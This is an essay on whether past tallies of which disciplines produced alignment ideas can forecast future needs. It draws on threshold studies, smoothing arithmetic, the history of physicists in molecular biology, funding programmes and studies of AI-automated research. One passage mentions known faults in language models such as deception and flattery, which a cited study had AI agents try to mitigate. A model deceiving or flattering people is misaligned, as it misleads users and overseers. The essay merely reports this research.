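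Comparing only people very close to a threshold reduces that problem. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared young scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. It used several ranges of scores around the cut-off and checked that applicants did not bunch on one side of it. The scientists who narrowly missed were later more likely to publish highly cited papers than those who narrowly won.

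Some of the scientists who missed had left, so those who remained might have been the stronger ones. To check this, the researchers removed enough of the weakest winners to match the losses and repeated the analysis. The advantage in average citations and in the chance of a highly cited paper remained, but the difference in the number of such papers per person was no longer statistically significant. An alignment fellowship that tracked only people still in the field could not make this check.

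A result from one threshold may not apply at another. *The long-run effects of secondary school track assignment* compared pupils on either side of the boundaries between school tracks. At the lowest boundary, each extra year of education that came with the higher track was associated with about 10% higher wages. At the highest boundary, it was associated with about 7% higher wages for the 1977 cohort and a negligible difference in average wages for two later cohorts. Similarly, admitting only a few outstanding physicists to a fellowship would show little about the effects of a much larger intake.

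People also change their behaviour to meet a threshold. If a fellowship tests coding, physicists will learn to code before they apply, including some it rejects. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a comparison at the threshold captures the effect of getting in, but not the effect of preparing. Randomly varying the threshold helps, but isolating the effect of preparing still requires further assumptions.

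A lottery would be a simpler way to decide whom to recruit next. Reviewers could draw lots for the remaining places among the applicants they find hardest to choose between. The organisers could also randomly assign physicists to a group of their own or to existing teams, to test Wentworth's case for separation. Paying a random half of interested insiders to study physics for six months would show how much of a physicist's advantage people can get by reading.

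Two organisations could already try this. Tom Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving's organisation Resolution plans to have mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists work on alignment theory with a lot of help from AI. The Alignment Research Center offers ten-week visits to people who are strong in mathematics, including theoretical physicists, and makes full-time offers to those who fit. Both could start by keeping in touch with the people they turn down.

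## Whether past origins predict which disciplines future advances will need

A physicist who starts moving into alignment today may need a year or two to produce anything, so whoever funds the move has to guess what the field will need by then. The simplest guess from a tally is that if physicists produced 15% of past entries, they should produce about 15% of the next ones. This relies on the stability assumption, that the process behind the past entries will keep producing new ones in the same proportions.

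### What would have to stay the same

A discipline's share of a list depends on how many of its people work on alignment, how many good contributions each makes, and how likely each contribution is to be listed. Past shares can still predict future shares as the field grows, as long as the product of these three numbers grows equally fast for every discipline. But if physicists have 3 of 20 entries and funders double the number of physicists while nothing else changes, the physicists' expected share rises from 15% to 26%.

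Hiring based on a forecast of which disciplines will produce future alignment ideas changes what the forecast predicts, and can make it come true. If every laboratory recruits from each discipline in proportion to that discipline's share of past ideas, the disciplines that did well before will supply most of the people and probably most of the later ideas, even if other disciplines would have done better.

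There is a reasonable case that the disciplines alignment needs will stay much the same over a few years. Some skills, such as statistics, proof and the design of experiments on people, stay useful for a long time. Machine learning will presumably matter for as long as AI systems are neural networks. A record of where past ideas came from also has an advantage over intuition, because people who forecast without one tend to rely on a few memorable successes and never find out how often they were wrong. A forecast based on counts is at least explicit enough to score later.

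Future advances may need different disciplines from past ones because the problems themselves may change. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, the existing list mostly records which disciplines were good at the easier part of alignment.

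Fields also run out of ideas that are easy to borrow from other disciplines. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021) gives the example of Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on social networks, which cited journals in both sociology and mathematical biophysics. That combination was much more novel in the 1970s than it is now, partly because the paper was so successful. A later sociologist who borrows from mathematical biophysics may still do useful work, but is less likely to change the field.

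Successfully borrowing an idea from another discipline can reduce the count for that discipline. Once machine-learning departments teach an idea from physics, their own students, who count as insiders, can extend it. The share of advances made by outsiders then falls, although the field uses as much physics as before.

Access to models and computing also affects which disciplines contribute. When the Alignment Project began in July 2025, the UK government offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". If university psychologists could not run such experiments before, a low count for psychology partly reflects what they could afford. Cheaper access could change the disciplines' shares even if researchers' talent stayed the same.

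### Twenty entries and a discipline nobody has tried

Even if the process were stable, 20 entries would be a weak basis for a forecast. Suppose the 12 insider entries in the invented tally came from machine learning, and the 8 outsider entries came from physics (3), mathematics (3) and philosophy (2). Linguistics is also on the list of disciplines but has no entries.

Forecasting from the raw shares would give linguistics a 0% chance of ever contributing, which is far too confident. A common correction, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, is to add one to each count before calculating the shares. The total becomes 25, so machine learning gets 13/25 and linguistics gets 1/25.

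| | Entries so far | Raw share | Forecast after adding 1 to each | Forecast after adding 5 to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 12 | 60% | 52% | 38% |
| Physics | 3 | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Philosophy | 2 | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Linguistics | 0 | 0% | 4% | 11% |

The 4% for linguistics comes entirely from adding one to every discipline's count. Adding five would have given 11%, and the list gives no basis for choosing between them. The rule also implies a 45% chance that linguistics will produce at least one of the next 20 entries, which is a surprisingly strong prediction to make without evidence.

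The result also depends on how many disciplines the list-maker thinks to include. Adding nine more with no entries, such as anthropology and control theory, gives the ten disciplines with no entries a combined 29% of the forecast and lowers machine learning to 38%, even though nothing new has been learned about alignment.

Estimates for the disciplines with entries depend more on the data, but the range is still wide. With one added to each count, machine learning could plausibly produce between 5 and 16 of the next 20 entries, even if the field does not change.

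The tally of zero for linguistics would be more informative if we knew how many linguists had tried. If 3 tried and all failed, the true success rate for linguists could still be as high as 63%, by the usual 95% standard. If 100 tried and all failed, the rate is unlikely to be above 3%. The tally is zero in both cases, so a funder deciding whether to try linguistics has to think about what linguists know, such as how people resolve ambiguous instructions, and then perhaps pay for a few cheap attempts.

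### Physicists in molecular biology

People who want physicists in alignment sometimes point to molecular biology, where physicists played a large part in the early discoveries. Physicists' contributions to that field changed a good deal as it matured.

Max Delbrück had a doctorate in theoretical physics and turned to biology in the 1930s, after Niels Bohr suggested that understanding life might require ideas beyond ordinary physics. In 1943 he and Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, published an experiment on how bacteria become resistant to a virus. They grew many small cultures separately, exposed each one to the virus and counted the survivors.

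If exposure itself made a few bacteria resistant, the number of survivors per culture should have had a variance close to its average, as ordinary random counts do. If bacteria instead mutated by chance while growing, an early mutation would leave many resistant descendants, so a few cultures would have far more survivors than the rest. The counts varied much too widely for the first explanation. Luria thought of the experiment and Delbrück worked out the mathematics.

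At that stage a newcomer could help decide which questions to ask, because few people had settled on any. From 1945 Delbrück's summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York, taught newcomers to work with bacterial viruses. The field soon produced its own researchers too. Francis Crick, who proposed the double helix with James Watson in 1953, had trained in physics, but Watson was a zoologist who had done his doctorate under Luria.

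The theorists did worse with the genetic code, the rule by which DNA specifies proteins. The physicist George Gamow proposed a code in 1954, and for several years he, Crick and others worked on elegant codes that turned out to be wrong. Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist outside their circle, and Heinrich Matthaei identified the first word of the code in 1961. They added artificial RNA with a single repeating unit to an extract of bacterial cells and checked which protein it produced. Crick and his colleagues showed in the same year that the code is read in threes, but by then Crick had spent more than ten years in biology.

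Extending a 1953 tally of disciplines would probably have led someone to expect, wrongly, that physicists would crack the genetic code. But physicists continued to contribute to biology after the code was solved. Walter Gilbert, a theoretical physicist who moved into biology around 1960, shared a Nobel prize in 1980 for a chemical method of reading DNA. Joachim Frank, whose doctorate was in physics, shared one in 2017 for work on imaging molecules with electron microscopes. These later successes depended more on laboratory methods and instruments than on new ideas about which questions to ask.

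This is one field, and people remember it because the physicists did well. Its history rarely mentions physicists who tried biology for a few years and went back to physics. But the example does suggest that a count of physicists is too coarse to predict which disciplines future advances will need, since the label "physicist" covered quite different work in 1943 and 2017.

### Testing a forecast against later entries

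Researchers could test whether each discipline's past share of contributions predicts its future share. They would choose a cut-off date, list the contributions made before it, and forecast each discipline's share of later ones. To check the forecast, they would either wait for new contributions or choose a cut-off date far enough in the past.

The forecast also needs to be compared with others, because almost any forecast that gives machine learning a big share will look fairly good. One alternative gives every discipline an equal share. Another uses each discipline's share of the people working on alignment at the cut-off, if that count is available. The table compares these forecasts on 20 invented later entries.

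| | Share of later entries | Forecast from past entries | Equal shares | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 50% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| Physics | 5% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Philosophy | 5% | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| Linguistics | 15% | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| Share forecast for the wrong discipline | | 20% | 35% | 25% |

The bottom row is half the sum of the gaps between forecast and result, so that an entry predicted for physics that went to mathematics counts once. The past record gives the most accurate forecast, but it beats headcount by only 5 percentage points, or one entry in 20. A convincing test would need several cut-off dates or a much longer list.

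Hindsight could easily bias a result this close. If two borderline contributions from mathematics among the later entries were replaced with two from machine learning, headcount would become the better forecast, with 15% in the wrong place compared with 19% for the other. Someone who knows the forecasts and hopes that one of them wins could make that swap without noticing. So someone who doesn't know the forecasts should choose the later entries, by a rule fixed in advance.

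The earlier list has the same weakness. Someone who reconstructs the influential ideas of 2022 in 2026 knows which ones companies went on to use, and would rank them accordingly. Taking the list from reviews or course syllabuses published in 2022 would be safer, as long as it keeps ideas whose reputation has since fallen in some respects, such as sparse autoencoders.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) shows that this kind of test is practical, although it tested language models' research proposals rather than disciplines. It gave six models a snapshot of the research literature frozen at 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, and measured how closely the proposals matched what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models reached 18% of the human level at matching ideas. A similar test would work for disciplines, by comparing each discipline's share of ideas up to a cutoff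 year with its share afterward.

One year may be too short to judge influence. Lin and colleagues measured whether a paper sets a new direction by comparing later papers that cite it alone with those that also cite the work it built on. Papers with unusual combinations of sources were nearly twice as likely to set a new direction, but their scores took ten years or more to settle. A test that ends after two years will probably favour disciplines whose work looks familiar to the people choosing entries.

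Alignment is too young for a ten-year test of this kind. A 2016 cut-off would come before the 2017 paper on human preferences and nearly everything else on a modern list. Older fields could show whether a discipline's past share of ideas usually predicts its later share, but nobody seems to have checked.

### What funders are betting on

Funders can't wait for such a test. The largest public investment in alignment research across many disciplines is the Alignment Project, whose website says that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". The British fund launched with £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, which is large by the field's standards. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before the launch.

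The programme organised its call for proposals by discipline. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions for each field, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggests that readers go straight to their own. It warns that a longer section is not necessarily more important, since length mostly reflects what the institute and its collaborators had already worked on. The same warning applies to tallies of disciplines.

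UK AISI chose the 60 winners from a shortlist of 101 proposals. It names some of their fields but gives no count for each, so using the portfolio to forecast each discipline's share would require classifying every winner. Besides the economists Bergemann and Morris, its examples include the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. They are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns. The fund is also backing insiders, such as LawZero, a non-profit founded by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

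Smaller programmes are making similar bets. The Alignment Research Center offers visits for theoretical physicists, and Resolution plans to bring together mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists.

All of these are forecasts, not evidence that a discipline is useful. The grants also make extrapolating from a tally less reliable, because they pay people to try alignment research who might otherwise have stayed away. If economists have more entries in 2030, some of the increase will be due to the money. The money may not continue at this rate either. The institute had planned another round for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

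Funders could learn more from their grants by writing down, before seeing the results, how many useful contributions they expect from each discipline. The institute already assessed every application for feasibility, innovation and the team's ability, among other things. Comparing those assessments with the results would show whether its reviewers predict success better than a count of disciplines does.

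### Research done by AI systems

The strongest reason to doubt the stability assumption is that AI systems now do a good deal of research themselves. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, with a version that a computer can check. The result means that no method can compute the permanent of a table of numbers using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size, although such methods exist for the similar-looking determinant.

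Anyone who was asked in 2025 which outside discipline the problem needed might well have named algebraic geometry, because a long-running programme called Geometric Complexity Theory had tried to settle the problem with tools from that field and from representation theory. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the new proofs don't use that programme. They end with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the theory of computation.

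There are two opposite arguments about how such systems affect the demand for outsiders. One is that models will supply the outside knowledge. Models are trained on texts in physics, economics and linguistics, so a machine-learning researcher who doesn't know which textbook to open can ask one. This weakens Wentworth's case for physicists, which depended on people recognising a familiar tool. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for a classic network problem. Its three human authors checked and then simplified the work, and they credit AI with all the main ideas.

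Some direct evidence comes from alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents surveyed the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people offered ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

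The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods, which the people could not do, and because the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. All the people had worked in AI safety for at least a year, so the study doesn't show what an economist or a psychologist new to the field would have suggested. Still, the agents' scores kept rising while the variety of methods they tried stayed flat or fell slightly. On problems with a clear score, persistence may matter more than a wide range of ideas, which would weaken the argument that alignment needs many disciplines.

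The other argument is that good judgement becomes scarcer as research gets faster. In an invented example, a researcher spends 80 hours learning the methods and doing the work, and 20 hours choosing the problem and judging the result. If AI cuts the 80 hours to 5 and leaves the 20 unchanged, choosing and judging go from a fifth of the researcher's time to four fifths. The number of people who are good at choosing and judging then limits how much research gets done.

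So far, models seem to be better at carrying out research than at choosing it. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models fixed problems in AI development and had them design successive experiments. The best model used its computing budget about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. But Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

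Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement because experts may share a mistake. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this problem. Its human reviewers rated proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The models were apparently not finding good questions that people had overlooked, though reviewers can also undervalue unfamiliar work.

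Judging results may be harder in alignment than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof of VP ≠ VNP, but not whether a test for honesty measures what people care about. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment includes many tasks like this, where human judgement is also unreliable, including deciding which lines of research to pursue. They also expect AI systems with the same training to make related mistakes, so ten AI-written studies may be worth much less than ten independent ones.

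If that is right, reviewers from different disciplines could be valuable because their mistakes differ from the models' and from each other's. A psychologist might notice a badly designed questionnaire that a model and a machine-learning researcher had both accepted. Bowkis and colleagues don't test this. Reviewers new to alignment would also presumably miss some errors that insiders catch.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) helps to reconcile the two arguments. Running experiments towards a given goal should be fairly easy to automate, but deciding what to aim for and how to measure it should be harder, because there is no clear signal of progress. Outsiders who mainly bring techniques therefore look less necessary than they did, while those who can say what an alignment test should measure look more necessary. This would probably favour some philosophers and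 psychologists over physicists who retrain as engineers, a shift that a count of who invented past methods would do little to predict.

This advantage may not last long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. They rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and they attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

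If they are right this time, a programme that pays for a five-year doctorate will produce its first graduates after human researchers have stopped being the main source of new ideas. It would make more sense to recruit people who can contribute within months using what they already know. If governments or companies slow development, people will have more time to retrain, and the slower programmes will look better.

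Future list-makers will also have trouble identifying where ideas came from. Anyone who goes by the author list would credit the new network algorithm to three theoretical computer scientists, although they say the main ideas were not theirs. The obvious remedy is to count AI systems as a separate category. In a list that ended in 2022, that category would probably have had no entries, and a forecast made by adding one to each category's count would have given it about 4% of the next twenty entries.
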